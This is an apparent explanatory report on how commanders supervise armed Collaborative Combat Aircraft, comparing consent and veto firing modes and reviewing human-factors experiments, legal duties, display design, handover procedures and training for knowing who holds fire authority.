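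Both samples were small, so a moderate effect of reliability could have gone undetected. Still, people might plausibly respond strongly when a system's accuracy falls from 80 to 20 percent, as in Scielzo and Lin's missions, but barely respond when it falls from 90 to 70 percent. Over ten reports, software that is 90 percent reliable makes one mistake on average and software that is 70 percent reliable makes three, a difference that chance will often hide. Over a thousand reports, the less reliable software makes about 200 more mistakes, which would be clear in a squadron's records even if no single pilot had noticed.

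### Advice that stops a shot

Participants in the radar experiment found out after each decision whether they had been right, but a commander in combat may not find out for hours, if ever. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied what people do without such feedback.

In two experiments, 558 civilians made decisions about simulated drone strikes. They saw eight images in quick succession, each marked for about two-thirds of a second as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot or on-screen machine agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to launch a missile.

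Although the machine told people at the start that it could make mistakes, they changed their identification 58 percent of the time when it disagreed in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. They reversed their decision about the missile in 62 and 67 percent of cases, respectively. After the machine disagreed, the accuracy of their identifications fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent in the second.

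People who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to change it to match the advice. People were also more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, so bad advice in this task was more likely to prevent a justified attack than to cause a wrongful one. If commanders of CCA behave similarly, software that mistakes enemies for friends could lead them to pass up many justified shots without anyone firing at the wrong aircraft.

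This result may not apply to military pilots. The participants had no military training, and Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real procedures for identifying targets. The images were deliberately hard to remember, so deferring to a second opinion could be reasonable, and participants had no feedback to help them work out that this one was worthless. A fighter pilot also knows more about aircraft than these participants knew about the images, and may be harder to persuade. The experiment is better evidence that people need feedback to calibrate their trust than that military pilots will accept random advice.

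### Telling people how reliable the aid is

A commander who can't learn how reliable a system is from feedback could be told instead. Researchers tested this with soldiers' combat identification systems long before CCA existed. These systems work much like IFF on an aircraft. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* describes a "call and response" between two sensors, one of them on the soldier or vehicle being identified.

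In a 2009 experiment, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands gave participants a simulated aid of this kind, mounted on a rifle, and told only some of them how reliable it was. The researchers measured reliance through response bias, a person's readiness to call a doubtful target hostile. Unlike overall accuracy, response bias distinguishes cautious shooters from eager ones. People who were told the aid's reliability adjusted their response bias to it more appropriately than people who had to work it out themselves. As with IFF, the lack of a reply can be strong or weak evidence that a target is hostile, and a soldier who doesn't know the aid's reliability has no good way to tell which.

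Later Canadian work supports the idea. Justin Hollands told Motherboard about an automatic target detector that was biased towards certain answers. People who knew of the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it, and they detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whichever way it was biased.

Following a detector's known bias can help, but if designers make a detector over-sensitive so that it rarely misses an enemy, users who don't discount some of its alarms will fire at more false targets. Designers usually make underwater mine detectors sensitive because a missed mine is so dangerous, but frequent false alarms can lead operators to stop relying on them. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) compared a lower and a higher rate of false alarms from such a detector, and told one group of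 participants about the change but not the other. The rate significantly affected the responses of the group that was not told.

A briefing might say that a CCA identifies 90 percent of tracks correctly, based on tests over a desert in good weather, but the figure could be much lower against an enemy who is jamming the aircraft's sensors. It could also hide a large difference between how often the software misses enemies and how often it labels others as hostile. A commander deciding whether to fire needs to know how many of the tracks labelled hostile really are hostile. If only 10 of 100 tracks are hostile and the software is right about 90 percent of each kind, it will label nine enemies and nine others as hostile. Only half of the tracks labelled hostile would then be enemies, but a commander who misunderstands "90 percent accurate" would think nine in ten were.

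People seem to benefit more from information about a system than from feedback on how well they are using it. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), an experiment on automated decision aids, found that feedback meant to calibrate people's trust did not make their use of the aid more accurate, but making the aid's advice more transparent had benefits. A CCA's commander might therefore gain more from seeing which sensor produced a label than from a warning that they trust the aircraft too much.

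### Believing the report and knowing who fires

All these experiments concern beliefs about how well a machine does its job. In those involving attacks, participants knew the decision was theirs. None of the researchers varied what participants believed about an aircraft's mode or about who had to approve the shot. The experiments therefore bear on doubt about the target report, but not on the other three reasons for withholding a fire command.

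This gap affects how researchers should interpret the absence of a fire command. In trust experiments, they count a participant who doesn't act on a recommended target as not complying, and usually explain this as too little trust in the system. But a commander who expects the aircraft to fire by itself would also give no command, and might trust it completely, so the record of fire commands would look the same in both cases.

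Eye tracking would also not reliably distinguish a commander who expects the aircraft to fire automatically from one who has decided that the target is a decoy, because both may glance at the target once and turn to something else. An experimenter could tell them apart by pausing the simulation before the target leaves range and asking whether the track is hostile and what the aircraft will do if the commander says nothing. The studies of trust have concentrated on the first question.

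## Would letting the aircraft act with less human approval prevent missed shots?

The pilot in the hypothetical case didn't know that the aircraft needed an order to fire. In veto mode, it would have fired without one. Designers could therefore prevent this kind of missed shot by making the aircraft do what the pilot already expects.

Veto mode would also help a commander who thinks an order won't work or that somebody else has to give it, as long as the commander doesn't stop the shot. It would be little help to a commander who doubts the target report, because that commander would probably stop the shot.

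### The case for veto mode

In consent mode, someone has to notice a proposed attack, judge it and answer before the target gets away. Suppose four aircraft propose attacks at once, each proposal takes 15 seconds to check, and the targets stay in range for 40 seconds. The commander can approve two attacks in time and loses the other two targets, even if they understand the modes perfectly. In veto mode, all four aircraft would fire unless the commander stopped them, so the commander could spend the 40 seconds checking the two most doubtful targets.

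Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) warn in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* that requiring consent can overload a person who directs several drones. Their review includes estimates that one operator could manage twelve Tomahawk missiles that fly themselves, or five unmanned combat aircraft attacking air defences. In more recent research involving Oregon State University, one person supervised more than 100 ground and air robots without an undue workload, according to Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. Nobody could approve every action of a hundred machines separately, although the uses suggested for that swarm were jobs like firefighting and parcel delivery.

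The other argument for veto mode is that an aircraft could keep fighting if an enemy jammed its data link. But nobody could veto a shot without the link, so this is an argument for full autonomy within preset limits, which is harder to defend than a working veto.

### Thirty seconds to object

The best experimental support for veto mode comes from *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), an MIT study for Boeing. Each participant directed four simulated armed drones against 19 ground targets in half an hour. Nine of the 12 participants were Air Force officers or in officer training.

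The researchers assigned three people to each of four levels of automation. At the first three levels, a drone attacked only after the operator ordered it to arm and then to fire:

| Level | What the operator saw | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The schedule as a table of times | Operator |
| Passive | The schedule as a coloured timeline | Operator |
| Active | The timeline, plus warnings of busy periods and suggestions to request later deadlines | Operator |
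| Super active | The timeline, plus up to 30 seconds' notice of each arming or firing | Software, unless the operator vetoed it |

At the first three levels, a drone that reached its target circled there until the operator gave an order. The operator had 30 seconds to arm and fire before the target counted as missed. Operators knew the drone needed an order but sometimes forgot to give one.

The researchers measured how long the drones spent waiting for attention or doing something useless. Most of this time, 63 percent in a quieter session and 72 percent in a busier one, passed because operators didn't realise that a drone needed them, for example after forgetting to fire. Total waiting was lowest in veto mode (the "super active" level), which also had the best overall performance.

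The evidence that veto mode improves performance is limited. In the busy session, veto mode clearly beat only the active level, whose users wasted time trying to rearrange the whole schedule. The fairest comparison is with the passive level, which used the same timeline but left arming and firing to the operator. Veto mode saved operators the time needed to enter commands, but the two levels' scores did not differ significantly. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the passive level probably offered the best balance of performance and drawbacks. With three people at each level, though, the study could easily have missed a real benefit of veto mode.

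During each session, messages with an audible alert removed some targets from the list. Operators still destroyed eight of these targets, seven in the busy session. The manual level had the most of these wrongful strikes, and veto mode had more than the passive and active levels, but the numbers were too small to show a real difference.

At the manual level, someone had to order the wrongful strike, and the researchers suspect that operators had fallen into a fast, automatic routine. In veto mode, the strike went ahead unless the operator stopped it. The researchers thought these operators had become complacent about firing, even though they kept good track of where the drones were.

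Operators in veto mode correctly cancelled an arming or firing 13 times. They used the veto box five times and removed the target from the drone's route the other eight times. A commander of a real aircraft might also try to stop a shot by changing the plan, so designers would have to make sure that doing so stops the missile.

The software's task in this experiment was easy because it carried out a schedule of attacks on known ground targets and never had to distinguish a fighter from an airliner. The operators also had no aircraft of their own to fly.

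Even in veto mode, one person can direct only a limited number of aircraft. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) estimates that lapses in awareness reduce that number by 36 percent in this mode. An operator who could direct ten drones without these lapses could realistically direct about six.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) compared consent and veto in a task where the machine had to identify targets. The 41 participants, more than half of whom had never used a drone, each watched four simulated, unarmed reconnaissance drones look for soldiers along several routes. After each five-minute mission, the participant chose a route without enemies for a convoy.

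Each participant tried four levels of automation. In "manual", the drones found soldiers and the participant labelled them as friendly, enemy or neutral. In "advice", the software suggested a label, in "consent" it filled one in for the participant to confirm, and in "veto" it labelled the soldier without waiting for confirmation. The automation was about 92 percent reliable at both finding and labelling soldiers.

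| Result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Wrong routes chosen, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Results for identification, workload and distress were better in consent and veto than at the other two levels, and did not differ significantly between consent and veto. Participants therefore gained almost nothing by giving up the confirmation step. They also corrected fewer of the software's wrong labels in veto than in consent, and found fewer of the soldiers it had missed. However, each mission contained only two errors of each kind, and Rebensky and colleagues report no statistical test of these differences.

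The study's version of veto is also more permissive than veto mode on an armed aircraft. The software labelled a soldier immediately, and the participant could change the label afterwards. A commander can't count on correcting a missile launch in the same way. A countdown before launch might draw more attention to each decision, but it would also leave less time to make it.

Rebensky and colleagues favour requiring human consent for identification, especially in military work. Ruff and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the early 2000s. Cummings and colleagues report that people controlling up to four simulated drones performed best, understood the situation best and trusted the system most when it asked for consent. The MIT results seem to conflict with this, but the software there was carrying out preplanned strikes, which left the operator fewer judgments to check.

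However, requiring consent doesn't guarantee that people check carefully before giving it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either between the goals in an instruction or in how the automation would carry it out. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially when they were short of time.

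In Olson and Sarter's study, pilots were most likely to miss conflicts in how the automation carried out an instruction when it did more than they expected. A CCA's commander could make the same mistake by approving an attack on one jet without noticing that the software would apply the approval to all four jets in the group. Olson and Sarter attribute the missed conflicts to poor feedback and the difficulty of predicting what the system would do next.

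People can also start approving proposals out of habit. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues in which operators of simulated combat drones had to accept or reject each proposed plan. The operators got used to "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals" and destroyed more objects that weren't targets at higher levels of automation.

### What silence costs in each mode

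A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when the commander's silence costs more in consent mode than in veto mode.

Let s be the chance that the commander doesn't answer in time, and let p be the chance that a target within the limits is hostile. As before, L is the loss if a hostile target is left alone and F is the loss from a wrongful shot. Assume that every missile hits and that commanders who do answer are right. A silent commander loses hostile targets in consent mode and lets wrongful shots through in veto mode, so the expected loss per target is

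consent mode: s × p × L

veto mode: s × (1 − p) × F

With L = 100, F = 200, p = 0.9 and s = 0.2, the expected loss per target is 18 in consent mode and 4 in veto mode. If only half the targets are hostile, the expected loss is 10 in consent mode and 20 in veto mode. Veto mode is better when p is greater than F/(F + L), which is two-thirds here. If a wrongful shot were twenty times as bad as a missed one, p would have to be above about 95 percent for veto mode to be better.

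This comparison doesn't depend on s, the chance that the commander doesn't respond. A busier commander makes both modes worse in the same proportion, so workload alone is no reason to prefer veto mode. The choice depends on how often the aircraft would be right about targets that nobody checks. The Patriot shootdowns are a warning that crews can greatly overestimate this accuracy.

In practice, the chance of silence, s, may depend on the mode, since people may check less when the machine can act without an answer. If s were 20 percent in consent mode but 60 percent in veto mode, veto mode's loss in the first example would rise from 4 to 12, which is still less than consent mode's 18. But if a wrongful shot were also four times as bad as a missed one, veto mode's loss would be 24.

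Veto mode therefore makes most sense against something like a missile heading for the formation, because there is little time to respond and, with good sensors, little chance of mistaking it for an airliner. The pilot in the hypothetical case faced something closer to a distant, unidentified aircraft, the kind of target for which veto mode makes least sense.

### Army crews with real guns

None of these experiments involved real weapons. When the US Army tested armed robotic vehicles on live-fire ranges, the equipment caused delays that more permission to fire would not have fixed.

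In October 2018, a crew of soldiers and a crew of Marines tried the Army's Robotic Wingman at Fort Benning, Georgia. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes how each crew rode in one Humvee and operated an armed, unmanned one. An engineer drove the crewed vehicle. The other four people aboard were a vehicle commander, a sensor operator who measured the distance to targets with a laser, an operator who drove the robotic vehicle, and its gunner. The vehicle commander authorised each engagement and the gunner pulled the trigger, which was a strict form of consent because fire authority and the fire command belonged to different people.

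Each run had up to seven engagements worth 100 points each, with targets exposed for 50 seconds. The crews practised without ammunition (dry runs) and with blanks as well as firing live rounds:

| Run | Soldiers, out of 700 | Marines, out of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| First dry run, 22 October | 519 | 477 |
| First live run, 23 October | 306 | 178 |
| Blank run, 24 October | 655 | 543 |
| Last dry run, 25 October | 677 | 579 |
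| Second live run, 25 October | 563 | 327 |

In the first live run, the score sheet lists three of the seven engagements for each crew as "Did Not Fire". Schaefer and colleagues don't explain these entries, which could be read as missed shots. Both crews have the entry for the same three engagements, and the log of problems has nothing for any of them. A shared cause, such as a change to the test, therefore seems more likely than both crews hesitating at the same points.

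The log does record the causes of many other delays. Guns misfired, screens froze, the laser gave wrong distances, and gunners sometimes had no control of the weapon. Some problems came from coordination. In one dry run, the vehicle commander had the robotic vehicle moved to a position where the gunner couldn't turn the weapon far enough left to aim, so the crew had to try again.

One fault was close to mode confusion. The gunners normally disarmed the weapon between targets. If they then pressed a switch on the control grip, the weapon entered a "surveillance mode" that raised the gun while the camera kept its angle. Switching between armed and disarmed could therefore make the gun and the picture jump. The engineers had designed the mode this way but hadn't expected crews to disarm so often, and they later disabled the mode on the vehicle.

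More automation could have saved time while still leaving a person to pull the trigger. In the simulator, the crews had used software that turned the gun towards a target marked by the sensor operator. They wanted the same software on the real vehicle, where gunners had to aim by remote control. A CCA could similarly turn towards a target and prepare its missile while the commander decides, so that a late approval still leaves time for the shot.

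The live runs also gave the crews good reasons to want control over firing. In one, the gun jumped upward on the gunner's screen three times during a trigger pull and fired so high that the crew had to cease fire. In another, the gun kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch. Crew members said that losing the connection damaged their trust, and they felt unsafe with the weapon because it was unreliable.

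In a later trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, even crews who shot well had low trust. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports live-fire results for four crews. Three scored at least 600 out of 700. The least experienced crew scored 299 because its members were slow to identify targets and took too long to engage and destroy them.

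On a scale from 1 to 7, operators of the robotic vehicles rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at 1.57 on average, and gunners rated it at 3.50. Soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand despite substantial training on the automation. Brewer and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the technology was new and at an early stage. If pilots similarly distrusted a CCA in veto mode, they might stop so many shots that the mode would prevent few missed shots.

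Neither trial compared consent with veto, so the scores can't show which would have worked better. The conditions also differed greatly from air combat. During live fire at Fort Benning, wheel chocks held the robotic vehicle in place. The crew sat in one vehicle and could talk to each other, whereas a fighter pilot may direct a CCA alone while flying. A ground vehicle can stop and wait when it loses its link, but an aircraft has to keep flying.

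### The duty to check and to cancel

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to verify the target, choose a method that minimises harm to civilians, and judge whether the expected harm is proportionate. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if new information casts doubt on it. Davit Khachatryan, an international lawyer, applies these duties to uncrewed wingmen in the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025). The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but the Pentagon accepts corresponding duties under customary law in its law of war manual.

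The law requires care, not perfect results, and how much care is enough depends on the information reasonably available at the time. A pilot with a few seconds and a poor sensor picture doesn't have to verify as much as one with several minutes and a clear picture.

Khachatryan thinks uncrewed wingmen could help pilots meet this duty. An aircraft that flies ahead can draw enemy fire and provide earlier sensor data, giving the pilot more time to look for civilians and reconsider the attack. But the pilot would then face higher legal expectations. A mistake that would be excusable in confusion may be negligent if the wingman had provided the information needed to avoid it.

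That weakens the argument that veto mode is necessary because commanders have no time. If the aircraft gives its commander more time, there is less excuse for letting a shot go ahead unchecked, and if it doesn't, the commander may not have time to veto the shot either.

A defender of veto mode could argue that approving a shot in the last two seconds would add little if people have already taken precautions before the flight, such as limiting the aircraft to an area closed to civilian traffic. This is a reasonable answer for verification, but it doesn't cover the duty to cancel a shot when something changes, such as an airliner straying into the area.

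Khachatryan argues that attackers can fulfil the duty to cancel an attack only if the operator can reliably override the machine. He doesn't argue that veto mode is unlawful, but he wants guaranteed limits on how long an override takes to arrive, even under jamming. He also wants realistic trials with decoys and civilian traffic, in which operators must recognise doubt and abort attacks while supervising the aircraft.

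These delays could use up much of a veto period. Suppose an aircraft sends a warning 15 seconds before it fires, and the warning and the commander's stop order each take three seconds to cross a jammed link. The commander has nine seconds to notice the warning, judge the target and respond. If each message takes eight seconds, even an instant response would arrive one second after the launch.

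## What helps commanders know the current mode and who holds authority?

In the hypothetical case, a short message on the cockpit display might have prevented the missed shot if the pilot had read it while the target was still in range. Other mistaken beliefs need different remedies, few of which researchers have tested with weapons.

### What to put on the display

A display could label each aircraft's symbol with its mode, who holds fire authority, and whether the aircraft is waiting for someone. A label might read "CONSENT, AUTHORITY E-7A, WAITING FOR ORDER". The words "waiting for order" would correct the belief that the aircraft will fire on its own. The mode name alone might not, because a pilot can misunderstand what "consent" means. Naming the holder of fire authority would help pilots who wrongly leave the decision to someone else and those who wrongly think it is theirs.

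A label can also go unnoticed, as the word HOLD did in the Asiana cockpit, so an aircraft that urgently needs a person to act should have a stronger signal. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed people 90-second recordings of four simulated, unarmed drones on a search. In one recording, a drone failed to return to base and needed a person to take over. Its status changed to a request for human control, and an icon of a handheld controller blinked. Six of the seven drone experts who watched noticed the failure and said they would have taken control. The study did not test a version without the blinking icon, so it is unclear how much the icon helped.

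An aircraft in consent mode is almost always waiting for an order, so pilots would soon ignore a light that blinked whenever it was waiting. The light would have to blink only when the aircraft has a valid target and time is running out.

A commander also needs to know why an order has had no effect. Dudek's (2025) thesis at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit*, describes a simulator that shows the reason to a pilot commanding unmanned aircraft from a fighter. If the pilot orders an attack on a target that nobody has classified as hostile, a message opens beside the aircraft with the reason for the refusal. The pilot can then classify the target as hostile or look at the sensor images.

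That message could stop a pilot from resending the order or concluding that orders don't work. But a hurried pilot can also remove the obstacle by tapping "hostile" once, and the label then shows only that somebody wanted to shoot. Designers could make the pilot open the images first, which would add a few seconds.

### Why more explanation can make things worse

Each of these additions gives the pilot more to read. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the US Air Force's acquisition office, warned a training and simulation conference that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". Trevithick reports that Cropsey wants decisions about where to point and what to shoot to be largely intuitive. His model is the phone, which is very complex inside but simple to use.

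The comparison is weaker for modes. A phone is simple partly because it hides most of what it is doing, and a wrong tap rarely matters. A CCA display that hid the mode for simplicity would hide the fact the pilot most needs. Fraunhofer FKIE's *NIMBUS*, a German project on a shared interface for the armed forces' unmanned systems, aims to spare operators both excessive data and opaque automated decisions. These aims conflict, so designers have to choose which facts to show.

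The swarm study gives some evidence for showing less detail. In a first trial, 26 students watched drones that explained their actions in detail, and 83 percent couldn't understand or check everything that happened at once. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then put a short description of each event and the drone's response next to its symbol, and kept the longer explanation for cases where the software's confidence was low.

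They tested the new design on 78 online workers, who each watched one of five recordings, and on the seven experts, who watched all five. In two of the recordings, one drone reacted to mist while another started tracking a person. With short descriptions, 64 percent of the workers understood both events and how the drones responded, compared with 48 percent with detailed explanations. In the detailed version, only a quarter recognised that a drone had switched from searching to tracking, the kind of mode change that a CCA's commander must not miss.

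With about 16 workers per recording, the gap between 64 and 48 percent is only two or three people, so it could be due to chance. The workers also found the two versions about equally demanding, with median workload scores of 86 and 84.5. They were watching recordings of a rescue search and had no controls to operate or aircraft to fly, whereas a fighter pilot knows the equipment far better but has much less time to read.

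Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also conclude that explanations worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept the software's account too readily. Their evidence here is weaker. When a drone mistook an object for a person, workers answered 23 percent of the questions about the situation correctly, compared with 62.5 percent when a drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experts also believed the false report of a person. The comparison shows that people often miss a drone's mistakes, but it can't show that explanations are the reason, because every recording included some explanation.

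Filtering by confidence can leave out details when the software is confident but wrong. In the two-drone recordings, the software reported mist that wasn't there. The short version omitted the details because the software's confidence in this false report was high, and only two of the seven experts caught the error. A CCA that used the same filter would give the least explanation for an airliner that it had confidently labelled as a bomber.

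Mode and fire authority are settings, not estimates, so they don't depend on confidence in this way. The display can show them all the time in a few words, and the software's reasons can wait for the debriefing. A pilot who doubts the target needs more information, but a sensor image is probably better than a paragraph. Even images only help if the pilot has time to look at them. When one event happened, about four in five workers checked the drone's video or wanted to, but when two happened, only about one in five checked both videos.

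Trevithick notes that past proposals ranged from three to eight CCA per crewed fighter. With eight aircraft, a commander tracking three facts about each would have 24 to follow, while people in the swarm study correctly reported about four details on average, regardless of how many events there were. A display could instead show once that all eight are in consent mode, and then mark any aircraft that differs.

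### Choosing in advance what silence will mean

The Munich researchers let the pilot decide beforehand what an aircraft does when it has no orders. The pilot of Dudek's simulated fighter assigns tasks, such as investigating or attacking an object, and software works out the details and can choose which aircraft does the job. For example, the pilot presses a button and says "Blue investigate bravo two". The head-up display shows the recognised words, the new plan appears, and the pilot says "Accept" or "Decline".

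The speech software got 2 percent of test commands wrong in quiet conditions and 5 percent wrong with background noise. In a noisy cockpit, a pilot who gave 20 commands could expect one error, so showing the pilot the words before the system acts on them is worth the extra step.

Dudek and Schulte (2022), in *Meaningful Guidance of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, describe tasks as a common understanding between the pilot and the automation. This requires the pilot to know what the automation will do when given each task. In their system, an aircraft on a combat air patrol attacks enemy aircraft that approach. A pilot who thought a patrol meant only keeping watch would have approved those attacks unintentionally.

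The pilot uses a "policy page" to set what an aircraft does when it has no task. An aircraft told to hold its position can ignore enemy aircraft, attack those nearby, or withdraw to the crewed fighter. An aircraft told to support a teammate can attack enemies that threaten it, if the pilot ticks that option. The attack settings would break the Air Force's rule for CCA, but the page could offer "ask me" and "keep tracking" instead. A pilot who chose "ask me" would be less likely to expect a shot without an order.

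The page also has features that could cause new mistakes. Its settings don't expire, so a pilot can forget one made an hour earlier. The icon beside each aircraft shows what the aircraft is doing now, but its policy is on a separate page. Two circling aircraft could look the same on the map even though one would ignore an approaching enemy and the other would attack. When the pilot selects the whole team, the page highlights a setting only if every aircraft shares it. If "attack" is on for only two of four aircraft, it isn't highlighted, and the pilot could conclude that it is off for all of them.

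German Air Force pilots tried the system in four simulator studies, and Dudek concludes that the concept is suitable for commanding several unmanned aircraft. Software that flagged badly specified tasks could help pilots notice system errors, but pilots took longer with it than with software that proposed solutions. These results concern assigning tasks, which is a different skill from remembering twenty minutes later what an idle aircraft will do.

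A commander can't correct a wrong setting once the data link is down. *Conditional Behavior* (2021), by Carsten Meyer and Axel Schulte, presents a way of delegating to unmanned vehicles when the link is intermittent. For an armed aircraft, an advance instruction such as "if the link fails, do not attack" would also have to specify whether it cancels attacks the commander has already approved.

A lost-link instruction can become wrong during a flight even if the commander chose it. The Predator pilot at Nogales entered the lost-link altitude and then didn't update it. A commander who takes custody of the aircraft in flight may not have chosen the instruction at all, so the display should show it at the handover.

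While the link is down, the display can only show old information or estimates. Universität der Bundeswehr München's *Publikationen* lists another 2021 paper, by Meyer, Tobias Kreutz and Schulte, on how estimated mission data influence a commander's awareness during link loss. Estimates could help a pilot guess where the aircraft is, but displaying a guessed mode is risky unless it is marked as a guess. A display that shows "consent, last confirmed 40 seconds ago" would be much safer than one that shows only "consent".

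### Confirming authority aloud

A spoken confirmation could help when custody passes from one person to another, because a display can show the new commander's name without either person noticing what else changed. Pilots of two-seat aircraft already hand over the flight controls this way, but nobody seems to have published a trial of it with armed unmanned aircraft. The argument for it relies on incidents like the attack on the USS Stark, where the captain and the watch had different beliefs about the ship's readiness level and one spoken check could have exposed the difference.

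"You have Blue" would be too short a handover because it doesn't specify whether fire authority transfers with custody. The outgoing commander would need to say something like "You have Blue, in consent. Bravo two is approved for one more minute. Fire authority stays with me." The new commander could best show they understood by replying with a prediction, such as "If I say nothing, Blue attacks bravo two within the minute." Repeating the outgoing commander's words would show only that the new commander heard them. A commander who thought the handover had cancelled the approval would make a different prediction, and the outgoing commander could correct it.

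This takes radio time, which is scarce in a fight. In the Air Force Institute of Technology's model, time spent on the radio overloaded the simulated pilot. Crews would do best to complete handovers before the fighting starts.

Crews also skip procedures or recite them without thinking. At Nogales, the pilot didn't match the levers, even though the checklist already required it. Software could block the transfer of an aircraft until the new commander confirms its mode and open approvals. But if the outgoing commander is under attack and needs to hand over at once, blocking the transfer could leave nobody monitoring the aircraft. A sensible compromise might be to allow the transfer immediately but block weapon release until the new commander confirms the mode and approvals, although this would occasionally cause a missed shot.

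### Rehearsing mode changes and lost links

People in the familiarisation experiment avoided a mode they hadn't tried, so commanders should practise every mode and the changes between them. An instructor could switch a simulated aircraft to hold, let an approval expire or cut the link without telling the trainee. The instructor would then pause the simulation and ask what the aircraft will do if the trainee says nothing. The instructor should score the answer, because a trainee who misunderstands the mode can still destroy every target if the targets stay in range long enough.

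Cropsey also wants crews to make their errors in simulation before anyone's life is at risk. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, recommends repeated training, clear displays of system status, indicators of confidence and consistent behaviour from the aircraft. In one of Visser's scenarios, an F-35 commander lets MQ-28s choose their own small manoeuvres but keeps authority over weapons. Rehearsing this division would be useful, because a pilot who has just given the aircraft more freedom to manoeuvre could easily think it also has more freedom to fire. Visser's scenarios are hypothetical, so they are not evidence that such training works.

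### A manual for supervising software

Instructors need an agreed text to teach from. Search, the test pilot who had to redirect a CCA after an unexpected turn, proposed one in September 2026. Air Combat Command, which prepares the Air Force's combat units, has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for CCA. Search reviewed them and says that operators still have no guidance on how to tell whether an aircraft that surprises them is acting intelligently or malfunctioning.

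Search proposes a single manual for supervising autonomous software on any aircraft. The Air Force already has manuals for flight test and patient evacuation that cover many types of aircraft. The new manual would rate tasks by how hard they are for the software, which may have little to do with how hard they are for a person. For example, software trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to supporting troops in an area of another shape.

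Simulator runs would produce a "heatmap" of how reliably the software performs each task under different conditions. Search suggests rating the timing of weapon release, among other tasks. The map could help a commander who doubts that an order will work, or who trusts the aircraft too much in bad conditions. It wouldn't show which mode the aircraft is in.

A detailed map would take a lot of simulation. To be 95 percent sure that the software fails at a task less than once in 100 attempts, testers need about 300 runs without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A map with ten tasks, five levels of sensor quality and four levels of link quality has 200 squares, so it would need 60,000 runs. Computers can probably simulate that many for every software update, but that is too many for test flights, so the map's accuracy would depend on the simulator's.

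Search would also include the commander's attention among the conditions. A task would get a higher difficulty rating if it needed more commands than the commander had time to give. Suppose a patrol is likely to produce five targets in ten minutes, and its commander can send one order every five minutes. In consent mode, the commander can approve attacks on about two targets and will miss about three. Planners who saw this before take-off could give custody to someone less busy.

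The manual should also state what operators are responsible for when conditions change. This could help a pilot who knows the rule but holds fire for fear of punishment, if the pilot's superiors also follow the manual.

One objection to manuals is that they lag behind software. Search makes this criticism of aircraft manuals and argues that a single manual for all aircraft that share the software would be quicker to update than separate ones. That seems right, but a shared manual can still be a version behind, and a mistake in it would reach every fleet. It also couldn't give the exact mode names for each aircraft without becoming the kind of manual that Search argues against. Facts that change with an update, such as how long an approval lasts, belong on the display, where the software can show the value it is using.

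Teaching pilots to expect surprises could also make missed shots more likely. A commander who has learned to tolerate odd behaviour may see an aircraft circle near a target and assume that it is working out a clever approach, when it is waiting for an order. The manual would therefore need a firm exception telling commanders that if an aircraft has a target and isn't attacking, they should check whether it needs an order before assuming it has a plan.

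### One exchange, step by step

Suppose an F-22 pilot has both custody of Blue and fire authority. When a track called bravo two comes within range, Blue's synthetic voice reports, "Blue, consent, bravo two in range, labelled hostile. Authority yours. No shot without your order." The pilot says, "Blue, engage bravo two." The voice repeats, "Engage bravo two, one missile, valid thirty seconds," the pilot says, "Accept," and Blue fires. This exchange is invented, but its "Accept" step follows the Munich design.

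| Mistake | Does the exchange catch it? |
|---|---|
| The pilot expects Blue to fire on its own | Yes, from the words "no shot without your order" |
| The pilot thinks the E-7A must approve | Yes, if the authority entry is correct |
| The pilot thinks Blue is in hold and selects "engage" for practice | Yes, if the pilot listens before accepting |
| The software mishears "bravo two" as another track | Yes, if the pilot notices the wrong name |
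| The order never reaches Blue | Yes, because no reply comes |
| Somebody has withdrawn the pilot's authority by radio | No, unless they also changed the entry |
| Bravo two is an airliner | No, because the voice only repeats the label |
| The pilot says "Accept" out of habit | No |

It matters that Blue speaks first because a pilot who expects the aircraft to fire on its own has no reason to ask for its status. The exchange would not reveal the mistake in the hypothetical case if the pilot had to start it.

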